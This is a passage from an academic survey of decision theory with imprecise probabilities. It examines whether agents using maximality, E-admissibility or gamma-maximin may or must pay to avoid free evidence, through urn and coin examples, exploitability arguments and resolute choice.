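Her preferences are consistent with all of these predictions, but they don't make her choose this way. If she kept whatever she picked first, the chance to exchange it later would do her no harm. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a puzzle about choosing a holiday to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. Bradley concludes that preference and rational permission are less simply related than people usually assume. That would matter here because the second swap is permissible only if we assume that she may take either of two things when she prefers neither.

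### The common cause

Evidence and extra stages cause the same problem because each divides one choice into several. When the agent chooses a box without looking, or chooses between A, B and A − $1 all at once, maximality excludes the bad result because a better one is available. When she chooses in parts, she applies the rule to each part separately and may never compare the two results. Choices that are each admissible can then add up to a plan that was inadmissible at the start.

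As in Problem 2, the separate choices are best under different functions. The first swap makes sense if B is at least as good as A, and the second makes sense if A is at least a dollar better than B.

The swaps involve no uncertainty, so they don't depend on whether she must take the dollar in Hare's puzzle. Someone who thinks she may take the left box can deny that looking leads her to do anything wrong, but he has to agree that she is worse off with A − $1 than with A.

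## How to value a later choice that preferences leave open

In the swap and two-box examples, what the agent should do first depended on what she expected to do later. Maximality and E-admissibility often don't settle what she will do later, because they may permit either of two acts. A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from her later choices, so she can't work out what to do first if she can't predict them.

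An expected-utility maximiser can value a later choice between two acts even if she will be indifferent between them and has no idea which she will take. Both have the same expected utility, so she can give the choice that value. An agent who will have a preference gap between the acts has no shared value to use. In the urn problem that produces dilation, for example, learning the urn leaves her with a choice between a bet worth anything from −1 to 3 and staying out, which is worth 0.

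Considering one probability function at a time doesn't remove the difficulty. Under the function that puts all ten black marbles in urn X, the bet is worth 3 once she learns that the urn is X. The node where she learns this is therefore worth 3 if she will bet and 0 if she will stay out. She is unsure both how the marbles are split and what she will do, but her credal set covers only the marbles.

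Iskandar avoids the problem for gamma-maximin by evaluating complete policies, which specify an act for every possible result. The best policy in the urn problem is to bet whichever urn it is. This is worth 1 on every probability function, the same as betting without learning, so the information has a value of 0. Its value can't be negative on this method, because the agent can always pick a policy that ignores the result. But the method assumes that she will carry out her policy. A sophisticated chooser who follows gamma-maximin knows that she will stay out once she has learned the urn, so learning is worth 1 less to her than not learning.

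### Mrs Black and Mr White

Bradley and Steele address the problem by developing their picture of the credal set as a committee whose members share the same utilities. Mrs Black is certain that all ten black marbles are in urn X, Mr White is certain that they are all in urn Y, and other members think that they are split in various ways. The committee can learn which urn the coin picked, or pay a fee δ to bet without learning this.

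It may seem that the committee has to learn. Each member has a single probability function, so Good's theorem applies to each of them. Mrs Black would bet if the urn were X and stay out if it were Y, which she values at 1.5. Mr White would do the opposite, which he also values at 1.5. A member who thinks that each urn holds five black marbles would bet whichever urn it was, which is worth 1. Paying the fee is worth only 1 − δ to all of them. So they all seem to agree that learning is better, and a reasonable rule shouldn't overrule them when they all agree.

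But Mrs Black gets 1.5 only if she makes the later choice alone. If the urn turns out to be X, she will want to bet and Mr White won't, and she doesn't know who will get their way. If it turns out to be Y, she will want to stay out, but the committee may bet and lose. Mr White has the same worry with X and Y swapped.

If the committee uses gamma-maximin, the members know that it will stay out whichever urn it is, so they all value learning at 0 and would vote to pay any fee below 1 to avoid it. They have the same beliefs as before, but they now all oppose learning because they are considering what the committee will do.

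The committee represents one person with a credal set. When she calculates the value of learning using one probability function in the set, she should consider what she will actually do afterwards, which may differ from what she would do if that function were her only one. Under maximality, however, she doesn't know what she will do.

### Adding up sets of values

Bradley and Steele give a node several values, one for each act that will be admissible there. For Mrs Black, the node after learning that the urn is X has the values {0, 3}, because the committee may stay out or bet. The node after learning that it is Y has the values {0, −1}.

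Before learning, each urn has a probability of 0.5, so she needs to average the two sets. Bradley and Steele multiply a set by a probability by multiplying every number in it. They add two sets by taking every possible sum of a number from one and a number from the other. For Mrs Black, learning is therefore worth

0.5 × {0, 3} + 0.5 × {0, −1} = {0, 1.5} + {0, −0.5} = {−0.5, 0, 1, 1.5}.

Each of these numbers is the value of a plan the committee might carry out: betting only if the urn is X (1.5), betting either way (1), staying out either way (0), or betting only if the urn is Y (−0.5). The four computer programs in the ordinary urn bet had the same values, because Mrs Black has the same beliefs as the agent in that example. But unlike that agent, who could pick the program she liked best, Mrs Black has to accept whatever the committee does.

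The other members get different sets:

| Black marbles in X | Stay out either way | Bet only if X | Bet only if Y | Bet either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Mr White) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 (Mrs Black) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Comparing learning with paying the fee now means comparing sets of numbers. Bradley and Steele use interval dominance. On a probability function p, option g dominates option f if and only if

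the lowest value of g on p > the highest value of f on p.

Their extended version of maximality excludes f only if one alternative dominates it in this way for every function in the credal set. If every set contains just one number, this is the same as ordinary maximality.

Suppose the fee is 0.25, so that paying it is worth 0.75. Mrs Black's lowest value for learning is −0.5 and her highest is 1.5, so neither option dominates the other on her function. Her function alone makes both options admissible, because excluding either would require every member to agree, so the agent may learn which urn it is or pay not to.

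She may pay much more than 0.25. A fee of 1.4 leaves her with −0.4, which is still better than Mrs Black's worst case of −0.5. Refusal therefore remains admissible for any fee below 1.5, although the bet is worth only 1 before the fee. If the fee is above 1, every member expects to lose by paying, and they could all avoid the loss by learning the urn and then not betting. Mrs Black still can't call paying a mistake, because the committee might bet only if the urn is Y, which is when she is sure of losing. Gamma-maximin requires the agent to refuse the evidence, but it never lets her pay more than 1.

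Bradley and Steele chose this arithmetic because it is the most permissive they find plausible, which is also part of their reason for using maximality. They reason that if even the most permissive rule excluded learning, every stricter rule would too. But showing that the permissive rule always allows learning doesn't show that stricter rules do.

### Why learning is always admissible

Bradley and Steele prove that under extended maximality, learning free evidence is always admissible. The agent may be permitted to refuse it, or even to pay to avoid it, but she is never required to. The proof assumes that she updates by generalised conditioning, that her utilities are precise, and that she will choose once from the same acts whether or not she learns.

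Let p be any probability function in the credal set. For each possible result Eᵢ, let aᵢ be the act with the highest expected utility on p after Eᵢ.

After E₁, no act is better than a₁ on every function, because none is better on p. Maximality therefore admits a₁ after E₁, and it admits a₂ after E₂ for the same reason. So the plan of taking a₁ after E₁, a₂ after E₂ and so on is one that she might carry out, and its value is in the set of values that learning has on p. That value is

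p(E₁) × EUₚ(a₁ | E₁) + p(E₂) × EUₚ(a₂ | E₂) + …

This is what learning would be worth if p were her only function. By Good's theorem, it is at least as high as the expected utility on p of any act she could choose without learning. So the highest value of learning on p is at least as high as every value of not learning. Not learning would dominate learning on p only if its lowest value were above learning's highest, so it doesn't dominate, and a fee for not learning only lowers its values further. The same holds for every function in the set, so learning is admissible.

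Bradley and Steele's own version compares learning with the act that is best on p beforehand. An agent who doesn't learn may choose a different act if several are admissible, but this doesn't affect the result, because the other acts are worth no more on p.

The theorem guarantees less than Good's does. Maximality never excludes the act that a given committee member would have chosen, so each member can hope that the committee will choose it. The proof relies on that hope to show that refusing the information isn't required. It doesn't show that the hope is well founded, or that learning will benefit any member.

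The assumption that only one choice follows the evidence seems unnecessary. Suppose several choices follow, and consider the plan that is best on p. At the last node, the plan's act is admissible, as before. At the node before it, the plan's act has the highest possible value on p, so no other act there can dominate it on p. Repeating this argument back to the start shows that the agent might carry out the whole plan.

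The same argument applies to paying to remove an option. Adding an option to a later menu can't lower the value of the best act on p, and that act will be admissible, so leaving the option in place is always admissible. The agent in the earlier example had to pay 50 cents to cancel a later exchange because she was sure that she would make it. Extended maximality doesn't assume that she knows this.

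### Other rules and gaps in value

Bradley and Steele extend E-admissibility in a similar way. An option is admissible if there is at least one function in the set on which no alternative dominates it. The proof carries over. The act a₁ is best on p after E₁, so it is E-admissible there. No alternative dominates learning on any function, which is more than the definition requires. In the urn problem, too, learning and paying are both E-admissible for moderate fees.

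The result doesn't cover E-admissibility combined with Levi's optional tie-breaker. Together they require the agent to refuse to look at the coin in Problem 2. E-admissibility alone would permit her to take m whichever way the coin landed, which is worth more than buying m now, but the tie-breaker excludes m in both cases.

Gamma-maximin fails at the same step of the proof. In the urn problem it forbids betting if the urn is X, although betting is the best act on Mrs Black's function, so Mrs Black's set of values never includes the 1.5. The step would also work under a weaker condition, that the rule admits, after every result, the act that is best on one function, the same function each time. Gamma-maximin doesn't meet even this condition, because staying out both times isn't the best plan on any split of the marbles.

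Bradley and Steele prove their theorem only for precise utilities, but they don't expect problems in extending it to agents whose utilities are also imprecise. The extension does seem straightforward. If p is replaced with a pair of a probability function and a utility function, Good's theorem still holds for each pair, and maximality still admits the act that is best on that pair. Interval dominance compares options within one pair at a time, so the utility functions can have different scales. The evidence must not change the utilities, but it wouldn't be free if it did.

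In the example of two boxes with a holiday voucher in each, one utility function gives A a value of 12 and B a value of 8. On that function, looking inside first is worth 8.5, 10, 11 or 12.5, depending on which box the agent would take after each thing she might see. Paying 50 cents to take the right-hand box unseen is worth 10.5. Neither option dominates the other, so she may look or pay.

### Comparing menus instead of values

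Molinari instead compares sets of options directly. His example is a bet on White's painted coin that wins $100 if the coin lands heads and loses $90 otherwise. The bet is worth $5 before the agent sees which side is up. Once she has seen it, her probability for heads could be anything between 0 and 1, so she may bet or not. Molinari represents learning by the menu {bet, don't bet} and not learning by the menu {bet}, because she would bet if she didn't look.

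He then adapts maximality to choices between menus and calls the result set-maximality. A menu M is inadmissible if and only if there is another menu N that meets two conditions:

1. For every option in M, some option in N is better on every function.
2. For every option in N, some option in M is worse on every function.

Suppose that not looking costs a dollar. The menu for looking includes the free bet, which is better than the bet minus a dollar, so the first condition for excluding refusal is met. But the menu also includes not betting, which is worth $0 beforehand, less than a bet worth $4, so the second condition fails and refusal is admissible. Looking is admissible too, because paying a dollar gives her nothing better than the free bet. Molinari therefore agrees with Bradley and Steele that paying to avoid the evidence is permitted but not required.

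His menu for learning leaves out plans that depend on what she sees, such as betting only if "A" is facing up. Adding them doesn't change the verdict when the price is small. With them added, set-maximality agrees with interval dominance whenever refusing leaves only one act, as in the coin and urn cases. Both rules then exclude refusal only if every plan that might follow learning is better than that act on every function.

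The two approaches can disagree when both branches leave a choice open. In the earlier example, bet f is worth p, bet g is worth 1 − p, and p ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, so either bet is admissible. Before choosing, the agent can throw away 0.10 and get nothing for it, not even information. At p = 0.75, keeping the money is worth 0.75 if she then chooses f and 0.25 if she chooses g. Throwing it away is worth 0.65 or 0.15. Since 0.65 is higher than 0.25, keeping the money doesn't dominate throwing it away at this value of p. Extended maximality therefore permits her to throw away 0.10 and, by the same arithmetic, even 0.50.

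This permission is hard to accept. It comes from allowing that she might choose f if she throws the money away and g if she keeps it. If she had some reason to believe that, it could be worth paying to influence her later choice. But if throwing the money away won't affect her choice, she loses 0.10 whichever bet she picks. Set-maximality excludes throwing it away, because f is better than f − 0.10 and g is better than g − 0.10 on every function.

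So interval dominance is sometimes too permissive. But set-maximality also permits refusing evidence in the urn and coin problems, so that permission doesn't depend on using interval dominance. The theorem still holds under set-maximality. For each function p, the menu for learning includes the plan that is best according to p, and nothing on the menu for refusing is better according to p. The first condition for excluding learning is therefore never met.

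### When she knows what she will do

Both methods assume that the agent knows only that she will later do something admissible. People usually know more about themselves. Someone who has often been offered such bets may have noticed that she always turns them down when the odds are unclear. Maximality permits her to do this every time, and a sophisticated chooser should take the habit into account.

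Suppose she is sure that she would stay out whichever urn it was. Learning is then worth 0 on every function, while paying a fee of δ and betting is worth 1 − δ, so she must pay any fee below 1, like an agent who uses gamma-maximin. If she is sure that she would bet whichever urn it was, learning is worth 1 on every function, so she must not pay any fee.

Most people would be somewhere in between. Let s be the probability that she will stay out after learning. Suppose that it is the same for both urns and that her choice tells her nothing about how the marbles are split. Since betting either way is worth 1 on every function, learning is worth

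(1 − s) × 1 + s × 0 = 1 − s

on every function. She has to pay if the fee is less than s, and she has to learn if it is more than s. The table shows what she should do if the fee is 0.25, so that refusing is worth 0.75.

| What she expects to do after learning | X holds 0 black | X holds 5 black | X holds 10 black | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | Must pay |
| Bet or stay out, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Must pay |
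| Bet either way | 1 | 1 | 1 | Must learn |
| Bet only if the urn is X | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | May do either |

In the second row, the result depends on how she represents uncertainty about her own choices. If she has no idea whether she will bet, and so gives learning a set of values, she may do either. If she thinks she is as likely to bet as not, she has to pay. Someone who thinks ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 1/2 for White's proposition A should be equally reluctant to assign 1/2 here.

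In an intermediate case, she thinks that her chance of staying out is between 0.3 and 0.6, so learning is worth between 0.4 and 0.7. She must then pay to learn if the fee is 0.25, but she may pay or refuse if it is 0.5. A wider range gives her a free choice at more fees.

An agent who is certain what she will do later isn't always required to refuse the information or to accept it. In the last row of the table, learning is better than paying to refuse on Mrs Black's function and worse on Mr White's. Refusal is required when she expects to act in a way that is worse than refusing on every function in her set. This holds for any fee below 1 if she expects to stay out whichever urn it is, and for any fee below a dollar if she expects to take the left box whichever voucher it holds.

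She might wish she could be sure of betting, since she would then get both the information and the full value of the bet. A resolute chooser can make sure she bets by planning to. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* defends a principle about the value of evidence for resolute choosers.

Gamma-maximin requires refusal in the urn problem because the agent can infer from the rule that she will stay out. She can't infer this from maximality, but she may know it from experience, and then she is also required to refuse. Permission to refuse therefore becomes a requirement if we assume that she can predict her later choices well enough to rule out the admissible ones that would have made learning worthwhile. Bradley and Steele's theorem depends on the assumption that she can't rule out any of them. They favour rules that merely permit refusing free evidence over rules that require it,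 but an agent who follows maximality at every node and knows her own habits may still be required to refuse.

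## Whether refusing free evidence is irrational or exploitable

An agent with a credal set or preference gaps may sometimes pay to avoid free evidence, and sometimes she must. Bradley and Steele present this as a trilemma. Each of these claims looks true, but they can't all be:

1. Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
2. Incomplete preferences are not irrational, and sets of probabilities and utilities can represent them.
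3. Every plausible decision rule for agents with such preferences permits paying to avoid free evidence.

If incomplete preferences are rational and every plausible rule for them permits paying, then some rational agents may pay.

### Which claim to give up

Bradley and Steele doubt that paying to avoid free evidence could be worthwhile, because a sensible person who expected the evidence to be useless would ignore it. Savage made the same point, but an agent who uses gamma-maximin can't rely on herself to ignore what she learns.

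One reply is to define evidence as free, according to a decision theory, only if someone who followed the theory wouldn't pay to avoid it. Then nobody ever pays to avoid free evidence, but only by definition. Bradley and Steele reject this because Good's definition is intuitive and applies to many theories. Learning which urn the coin picked doesn't change the prizes or remove any options, and the agent still pays to avoid learning it, whether or not we call the evidence free.

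Another response is to deny that incomplete preferences are rational. Bradley and Steele treat this as a last resort, though they note that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein disagreed in 2009. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also lend it some support. In a passage that Neth quotes, they write that they know of only one theory that neither requires nor permits paying not to see free data, which is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that is countably additive and proper (its probabilities add up to 1).

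This doesn't prove that no other theory could pass, or settle whether it is reasonable to demand that a theory pass. The demand would exclude much more than credal sets. It would also exclude the fair lottery over all the whole numbers and the improper priors that statisticians often use, which spread probability evenly over an infinite range and so have an infinite total. Someone who finds the lottery and these priors acceptable has a reason to doubt the demand.

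The claim about decision rules depends heavily on the word "plausible". Suppose an agent picks one probability function from her credal set and uses it for every decision. By Good's theorem, she will never pay to avoid free evidence. But she will also choose exactly as if she had precise beliefs, so Bradley and Steele would presumably not count this rule as plausible.

They instead weaken the claim that paying to refuse free evidence is irrational, requiring only that refusing never be the only admissible option when the agent could take the evidence. Maximality meets this requirement if the agent can't predict which admissible act she will choose later, but gamma-maximin doesn't. For an agent with complete preferences, the weaker requirement still rules out paying, because if taking the evidence isn't worse than refusing it, taking it is at least as good, and paying to refuse is worse. This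 inference fails for incomplete preferences, where one option can be neither worse than another nor at least as good.

### What the refuser loses

Whether the weaker version is enough depends partly on what it costs to refuse. In the urn problem with a fee of δ, the payoffs are:

| | Marble is black | Marble is white |
|---|---|---|
| Pay not to learn the urn, then bet | 3 − δ | −1 − δ |
| Learn the urn, then bet anyway | 3 | −1 |
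| Learn the urn, then stay out | 0 | 0 |

An agent who pays δ to avoid learning the urn and then bets is δ worse off than if she had learned it and bet anyway, whatever the urn and the colour. The same is true of anyone who pays to avoid free evidence, because whatever she does next, she could have taken the evidence, done the same thing and kept the fee. For example, someone who pays 50 cents not to look in the two boxes and then takes the right-hand one gets the same holiday as if she had looked and taken it, but has 50 cents less.

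She is certain to lose only relative to another course of action. She may still win 3 − δ, and she expects to gain 1 − δ, so she ends up poorer than she started only if the marble is white or the fee is large. Her loss therefore doesn't conflict with the proof by Schervish and colleagues that the bets an agent must accept never add up to a loss in every state.

People who call such an agent exploitable could mean one of three things. The first is that she faces a *forced loss*, where every course her rule permits leaves her worse off, whatever happens, than some other course she could have taken. The second is that she faces a *permitted loss*, where at least one course her rule permits does so. The third is that a trader who knows no more than she does can profit from her. The limit on the trader's knowledge is needed because someone who knew how the marbles were split could win money from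 any bettor, however rational.

Under gamma-maximin, the agent faces a forced loss if the fee δ is below 1, because her rule then allows only paying the fee and betting. But she can't do better by learning and then betting without breaking the rule, which requires her not to bet once she has learned. Learning would therefore get her 0, so paying is better by 1 − δ on every probability function in her credal set.

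She would do worse without foresight. Suppose she is naive and picks the plan that looks best at the start, which is to learn the urn and bet anyway. She pays no fee, but after learning the urn she declines a bet worth 1. If the fee is 0.25, she loses four times as much as she would have by paying it.

Under maximality, the agent is permitted but not required to take the loss. She may pay the fee, or she may learn the urn and bet anyway without breaking a rule at any step. But if she knows that she always declines to bet when the odds are unclear, she must pay any fee below 1, so her loss is forced too.

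### Firms that sell ignorance

To see whether a trader could profit, suppose a bookmaker offers a customer the urn bet and a separate firm holds a sealed envelope that contains the urn's name. The firm will open the envelope and read her the name unless she pays 0.25. It doesn't need to know the name or how the marbles are split, and it takes no risk. A customer who uses gamma-maximin will always pay.

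So this agent is exploitable in the third sense, but the firm's profit comes from the bookmaker. A bet worth 1 to the customer costs the bookmaker 1 on average, and the customer pays the firm a quarter of this. If the firm had to offer the bet itself, it would lose 0.75 on the average customer. Since a gamma-maximin agent never pays as much as the bet is worth to her, no firm can make money by both offering her the bet and keeping the evidence from her.

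Extended maximality allows the firm to charge more, because it permits the customer to pay any fee below 1.5. A firm that supplied the bet and charged 1.2 to withhold the result would gain 0.2 per sale on average. It couldn't count on making any sales, though, because the customer may always choose to hear the result for free.

The firm also needs a customer who can't avoid the information on her own. If she can just leave the envelope closed, she pays nothing and ends up with exactly what she would have had by learning the urn and betting anyway. A second firm with a copy of the envelope would leave her worse off, since she would have to pay both firms not to tell her. But she still wouldn't pay a total of 1 or more, and if one firm would tell her regardless, she wouldn't pay the other.

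A gamma-maximin agent can also forgo money when there is no seller to profit from her refusal. In the urn problem, she would refuse to learn the urn for any payment below 1, just as she refuses to look at the coin for 0.05 in Problem 1.

The firm can charge her repeatedly. Suppose there are a hundred rounds, and in each one someone tosses the coin again, draws a marble from the chosen urn and puts it back. If the customer pays 0.25 every time, she spends 25 and expects to make 75, compared with the 100 she would expect from learning which urn was chosen each time and betting anyway. If she doesn't know which urn was chosen, black is as likely as white in every round, whatever the split of the marbles. She therefore learns nothing about the split from the colours she sees, and has no more reason to stop paying in the last round than in the first.

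But the firm does much less well if she can decide about all hundred rounds together. Suppose she would hear the names of all hundred urns before placing any bets. If X holds k black marbles, a bet is worth 0.4k − 1 in a round with urn X and 3 − 0.4k in a round with urn Y. These add up to 2, whatever k is. So if the coin picks X 54 times and Y 46 times, she can bet on 46 rounds of each kind and be sure of an expected value of 92. This is also about the average she can expect before the coin is tossed. Paying for ignorance and betting on every round is worth 100 minus the fees, so she would pay only about 8 in total, compared with almost 100 if she decided one round at a time.

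This resembles Levi's reply to Walley that an agent who expects two offers should treat them as one decision. It helps only an agent who expects all the rounds and can wait to bet until she has learned about all of them.

In a standard money pump, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to something she prefers. She starts with A and pays to get C, then B, then A again, which leaves her with thirty cents less. She strictly prefers every trade she makes. The trader needs only the three items, makes her no favourable offers, and can repeat the cycle until her money runs out. By contrast, an agent who pays to stay ignorant gets something she values, a good bet that she will actually take, and someone must keep supplying such bets.

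The two cases also differ in the effect of foresight, which leads the agent in the urn problem to pay the firm but keeps the agent with cyclic preferences from making all three swaps. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences knows that the trader will offer those three swaps in that order and leave if she refuses one. She can see that if she swaps C for B, she will then swap B for A, and end up with A and thirty cents less than she started with. She prefers to keep C, so she stops after the first swap.

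### A later self that one doesn't control

Defenders of refusal can therefore say that the agent with the envelope is doing the best she can, given what she will do later. She can't choose now to bet later, just as Odysseus can't choose to stay aboard unbound. Bradley and Steele treat what she expects to do later as a fact she has to take into account, like how the coin lands.

Neth shows that agents with precise probabilities can be in the same position. Someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann must choose one of three bets on the second toss. The safe bet always pays 0. Another wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails, and the third does the reverse. These two each have an expected value of −0.5, so she would now choose the safe bet.

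Ann can see the first toss before she chooses. If she conditions on it, seeing it makes no difference, since the tosses are independent. But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming 90% confident of tails after heads and 90% confident of heads after tails. She would then take a risky bet that would seem to be worth 0.7 but that she now values at −0.5. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 to her, so she must refuse.

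The first toss is irrelevant to the second here, so Ann has nothing to gain by looking. In another example, the coin has an unknown bias, and seeing heads should make her 2/3 confident of another head. She can choose a safe bet that pays 0, a moderate bet on either side that wins or loses 1, or a very risky one that wins 2 or loses 10. Without looking, she can't expect more than 0. If she looks and conditions, she will take a moderate bet on the side she saw, which is worth 1/3. If she becomes overconfident, she will take the very risky bet, which is worth −2 by the probabilities she now thinks she should have. So looking is worth

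(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2,

which is negative if ε is above 1/7. (Neth supposes that overconfidence would raise her probability to 0.9, but the moderate and very risky bets are then tied. She needs to be slightly more confident than that, say 0.95, to prefer the very risky one.)

Neth proves that these examples generalize. For any agent who gives some probability to not conditioning, there is some possible set of options for which she must refuse free evidence. Suppose she might end up 60% confident of something when the evidence supports only 50%. A bet on it that wins 9 or loses 11 is worth −1 at 50% and 1 at 60%. She would take the bet only if she made the mistake, so she is better off not looking at the evidence. The proof assumes that a wide enough range of payoffs is available and that her mistakes are unrelated to which act is best. Without the second assumption, an agent who doesn't condition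 because she is clairvoyant might gain by it.

Neth thinks it would be unreasonable to be certain that one will condition, because people often commit well-known fallacies and anyone might have a stroke. He also thinks this doubt explains some ordinary behaviour. Investors may avoid checking their shares every day because they would read too much into small movements, and teachers may mark essays without names because they would give too much weight to a student's earlier grades.

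If he is right, even Bradley and Steele's weaker principle is false as it stands, since Ann must refuse the evidence although she could take it. Ye's principle that evidence is valuable avoids this problem because it covers only agents who are certain that they will respond to the evidence rationally. Ann isn't certain of this, so she is no counterexample. Neth's partial answer is that his theorem also applies to an agent who is sure that her later self will be rational but unsure whether rationality requires conditioning.

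Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, challenges the restricted principle more directly with the example of an agent who is about to look at and smell a wall. She is 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. She gives a probability of 0.5% to its being white sandalwood under red light, and 0.5% to its being red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. She knows that it isn't both white and made of ordinary wood.

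According to evidence externalism, an agent who sees a red wall learns that the wall is red, not just that it looks red. So if the wall is red sandalwood, she becomes certain that it is red and that it is sandalwood. If it is white sandalwood, she learns only that it is sandalwood, because her evidence can't include the falsehood that it is red. She then rules out the ordinary red wall, and her probability for red sandalwood rises to 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 99.5%. If the wall is red but ordinary, she learns only that it is red, and her probability for red sandalwood rises by the same amount. In those last two cases, she can't tell that she has learned less than she seems to have, because the wall looks and smells just as red sandalwood would.

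So she knows in advance that her probability will rise whatever the wall is like. Suppose she can buy a ticket for $99.25 that pays $100 if the wall is red sandalwood. She now values the ticket at $99 and wouldn't buy it. After looking and smelling, she will value it at $99.50 or more and will buy it. By her current probability, that purchase would cost her 25 cents on average, so she should keep her eyes shut, even though all her evidence would be true and she would condition on it correctly. Das argues that cases like the wall count against the view that free evidence is always worth gathering and using, though someone who rejects externalism can ignore the example. Like Ahmed and Salow's bets on the unmarked clock, the ticket example works because the agent's possible pieces of evidence overlap.

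These examples show that refusing free evidence isn't always irrational, even for agents with precise probabilities. Neth concludes that critics should be more careful about faulting other decision theories for sometimes requiring agents to refuse it, since expected utility theory sometimes requires this too.

But Ann refuses because she might fail to condition as her theory tells her to, whereas an agent who uses gamma-maximin refuses because she expects to follow her own theory perfectly. Odysseus is more like Ann, since the song will drive him mad. The agent in the urn problem keeps the same values, updates in the standard way, and makes the choice that her rule requires. She might defend staying out on either urn taken alone, but she knows at the start that no split of the marbles makes staying out best on both.

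So the defence shows that refusing is sensible given what she will do later, but it doesn't justify that later choice. Someone who thinks gamma-maximin is irrational can agree that a person who will follow it anyway is right to pay the firm. Das's example is a better parallel, since his agent also does everything right later, but it depends on a disputed view of evidence.

### The price of violating independence

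An agent who uses gamma-maximin has complete preferences but violates the independence axiom. Bradley and Steele use a decision tree from Seidenfeld (1988) to argue that this violation is worse than having incomplete preferences.

The earlier bets f, g and h show how an agent can be willing to pay to avoid free information. A fair coin is tossed. On tails the agent gets g, and on heads she gets her choice of f or h. If she has to choose before the toss, she picks f, as before, because that arrangement is worth 0.5 on every probability function in her set, while the one with h could be worth as little as 0.325. If she sees the coin land heads first, she picks h, which is a sure 0.4, over f, which could be worth as little as 0.25. She can foresee this, so waiting to see the coin is worth only 0.325 to her, and she will pay any fee below 0.175 to choose without seeing it.

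Peter Wakker, also in 1988, gave a similar argument that covers other violations of independence. As Ye presents it, suppose an agent prefers b to a, but prefers getting a if E happens and c otherwise to getting b if E happens and c otherwise. If she finds out whether E happens before she chooses, she will choose b when it does, so she will get b if E happens and c otherwise. If she doesn't find out, she can choose to get a if E happens and c otherwise, which she prefers. She will therefore refuse to find out.

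The argument assumes that she still prefers b to a once she learns E. If she is instead indifferent between them but prefers the arrangement with a, she will still refuse some evidence, provided that her preferences are transitive and continuous. This is because a small enough worsening of a makes her strictly prefer b without changing which arrangement she prefers. If she prefers b to a but is indifferent between the two arrangements, the argument shows only that she doesn't mind whether she learns, which is compatible with Good's conclusion.

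The agent's probabilities can be exact. Ye gives an example that uses the risk-weighted theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak. To value a lottery on this theory, an agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each further improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. An expected-utility maximiser leaves this probability as it is, while the cautious agent in the example squares it. She chooses between two lotteries:

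| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Without more information, the lotteries are worth

Lottery 1: 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.28

Lottery 2: −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.14

so she chooses Lottery 1. Now suppose that she can find out first whether state 3 holds. If it does, both lotteries pay 0. If it doesn't, state 1 has a probability of 1/3 and state 2 has a probability of 2/3, and the values become

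Lottery 1: 1 + 1 × (1/3)² ≈ 1.11

Lottery 2: −1 + 5 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.22

and she chooses Lottery 2. Finding out therefore gets her the payoffs of Lottery 2 in every state, which she now values at 0.14. She will pay any fee below about 0.14 not to know. An expected-utility maximiser would choose Lottery 2 whether or not she found out.

People disagree about how serious this is. Wakker took it to show that violating independence is irrational. According to Neth, Buchak herself regards it as a serious cost of her theory. Al-Najjar and Weinstein made the same objection to theories, such as gamma-maximin, that allow ambiguity aversion (a preference for known odds over unknown ones). They wrote that these theories rationalise an aversion to information that "most economists would consider absurd or irrational". A defender of such theories can again reply that it makes sense for an agent who foresees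 a change in her preferences to plan around it, which explains why she pays the fee but does not reduce it.

An agent who uses maximality can't have her preferences reversed in this way, but she may refuse evidence for a different reason. In the urn problem, she has a preference gap between betting and staying out if she knows the urn is X, and also if she knows it is Y, but she prefers betting when she doesn't know which it is. She has this preference because any function that makes the bet bad on X makes it good on Y. Having the preference alongside the two gaps doesn't violate independence.

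Bradley and Steele conclude that it is better to give up completeness, since an agent with incomplete preferences may refuse free evidence but never has to. They add that a 1993 theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton effectively rules out an imprecise agent who has complete preferences and is never averse to information. If so, an imprecise agent with complete preferences must sometimes refuse free evidence.

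The advantage of incomplete preferences is smaller than this suggests. An agent who uses maximality must also refuse free evidence if she knows that she will stay out of the bet, and Bradley and Steele's extension of the rule permits her to pay more to avoid evidence than gamma-maximin ever would.

Still, an agent who uses maximality and habitually stays out can start betting instead without going against any of her preferences, and she will then have no reason to pay to avoid learning the urn. An agent who uses gamma-maximin prefers to stay out once she has learned the urn, so to stop paying she would have to change her preferences or act against them.

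## Plans, beliefs and rules that restore the value of evidence

An agent can stop paying to avoid information if she chooses resolutely, keeping to the plan she made at the start even when her later preferences go against it. Other solutions change her beliefs or the rule she uses to choose at each step. One leaves her choices unchanged and redefines what it means to value evidence.

### Choosing a whole plan

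An agent who pays to avoid evidence could always have taken it, acted the same way and kept the fee. That plan is better on every function in her set, so maximality, E-admissibility and gamma-maximin all rule out paying when she chooses among whole plans.

In the urn problem with a fee of 0.25, these are the lowest and highest expected values of each plan over all the ways the marbles might be split:

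| Plan | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the urn, bet either way | 1 | 1 |
| Pay 0.25, then bet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Learn the urn, stay out either way | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the urn, bet only if it is X | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Learn the urn, bet only if it is Y | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Gamma-maximin selects the plan of learning the urn and betting whichever urn it is. Maximality and E-admissibility permit that plan and the two plans that bet on only one urn. In Problem 1, a resolute agent who uses gamma-maximin looks at the coin, keeps the 0.05 and buys m however the coin lands. This is worth 0.15 to her, compared with 0.10 if she refuses to look.

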